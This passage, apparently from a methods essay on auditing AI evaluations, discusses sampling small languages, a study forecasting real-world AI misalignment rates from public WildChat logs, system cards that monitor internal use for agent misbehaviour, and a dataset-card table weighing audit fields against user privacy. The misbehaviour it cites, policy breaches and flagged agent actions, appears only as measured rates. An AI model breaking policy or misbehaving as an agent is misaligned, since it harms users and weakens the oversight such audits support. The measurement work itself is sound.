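Even a sample of this size would include too few conversations from small groups to rule out rare failures. A language with 0.1% of conversations would supply about 1,300 of the 1.3 million. If a failure appeared in none of those, its true rate in that language could still be as high as 230 in 100,000 conversations. For comparison, OpenAI predicted that GPT-5.6 Sol would break its harassment policy in 8.6 of every 100,000 turns. Williams and colleagues suggest oversampling risky conversations and then correcting for the oversampling. The same technique would work for languages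 with few conversations.

In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) tested whether outsiders could use WildChat instead of private logs to forecast real-world rates of AI misalignment. Forecasts from WildChat were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent ChatGPT data. That is surprisingly close, given how old and unusual WildChat's conversations are. Some forecasts missed by much more than the average, though 95% were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. Errors were much larger for failures connected with agents, which WildChat's short chats rarely involve.

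These results support using WildChat for rough estimates of how often a chatbot misbehaves. They don't show that WildChat can represent real users in a test of usefulness, since a model might make up facts about equally often in stories and tax questions but be far more helpful with the stories. WildChat also consists of conversations with OpenAI's models, so it may predict their behaviour better than that of other companies' models. Sheahan and Carroll urge AI companies to check open datasets against their private logs, which would give outsiders a known margin of error.

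Tests on real traffic can also have a very narrow default user. For the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI replayed more than 54,000 tasks that its own employees had given to its coding agent, Codex. Astra received about 53% fewer flags for more serious misbehaviour than the previous model. OpenAI cautions that this result is better evidence of risk inside the company than of risk among customers. The card also includes a test using ChatGPT conversations in which users had reported factual errors, so that test's default user is someone who noticed a mistake and reported it.

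Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 likewise draws on monitoring of internal use, where a few kinds of unwanted behaviour appeared in fewer than 0.01% of the replies checked. The card acknowledges that "output quality varies by language" and reports two multilingual benchmarks. To know how much that variation affects Claude's users, a reader would also need each language's share of use.

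### What a dataset card would need

Most of an audit would be routine if dataset cards included the fields listed in the table. The table also gives their privacy risks, since some of the most useful details could help someone identify a user.

| Field | Why an auditor needs it | Privacy cost | Safer form |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Target population, source and exclusions | To know what the score should describe | None | Publish in full |
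| Filters, with prompts removed per stratum | To see whom each filter excludes | Very low | Publish in full, merging tiny groups |
| Score weights, classifier and its error rates | To calculate and correct the ratios | None | Publish in full |
| Language, script and dialect | To find untested speakers | Low, but higher for small languages | Totals, with the smallest languages grouped |
| Country | To check local facts and rules | Moderate | Region, where a country has few users |
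| Local time | To compare day and night | Moderate, since an exact time can link a chat to other activity | Part of day, and weekday or weekend |
| Device and form of input | To find phone, voice and photo use | Low as a category, high as a full browser header | Phone or desktop; typed, spoken or photographed |
| Conversations per user | To stop a few people dominating | High if each chat carries a lasting identifier | Number of users with 1, 2–10 or more chats |
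| Age, education and first language | To check who took part | High when linked to chats | Separate survey totals |
| Goal and outcome | To tell whether the answer helped | High, since people describe private matters | A few fixed categories |
| Raters' backgrounds | To see whose taste the score reflects | Moderate for small panels | Totals for the whole panel |

In WildChat, the identifiers that would help an auditor could also expose users. Zhao and colleagues removed names, phone numbers and other personal details, but they acknowledge that the coded IP addresses and browser headers could still let researchers link one person's conversations. An auditor could use those links to limit each person to one conversation, but someone else could use them to identify a user by combining a town from one chat with a job from another. If the builders applied the one-conversation limit before release,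 they could publish the number of conversations per user and leave out the codes.

Crossing attributes makes this worse. If a builder divided 100,000 conversations among the 5,760 strata above, the average stratum would hold 17 conversations, and many would include one person or nobody. A stratum with one person is useless for scoring and risky to publish. Builders can avoid both problems by publishing tables that cross only two attributes at a time and merging any group with fewer than ten users. They should also state what share of conversations they merged or removed, so auditors know how much usage the tables can't describe.
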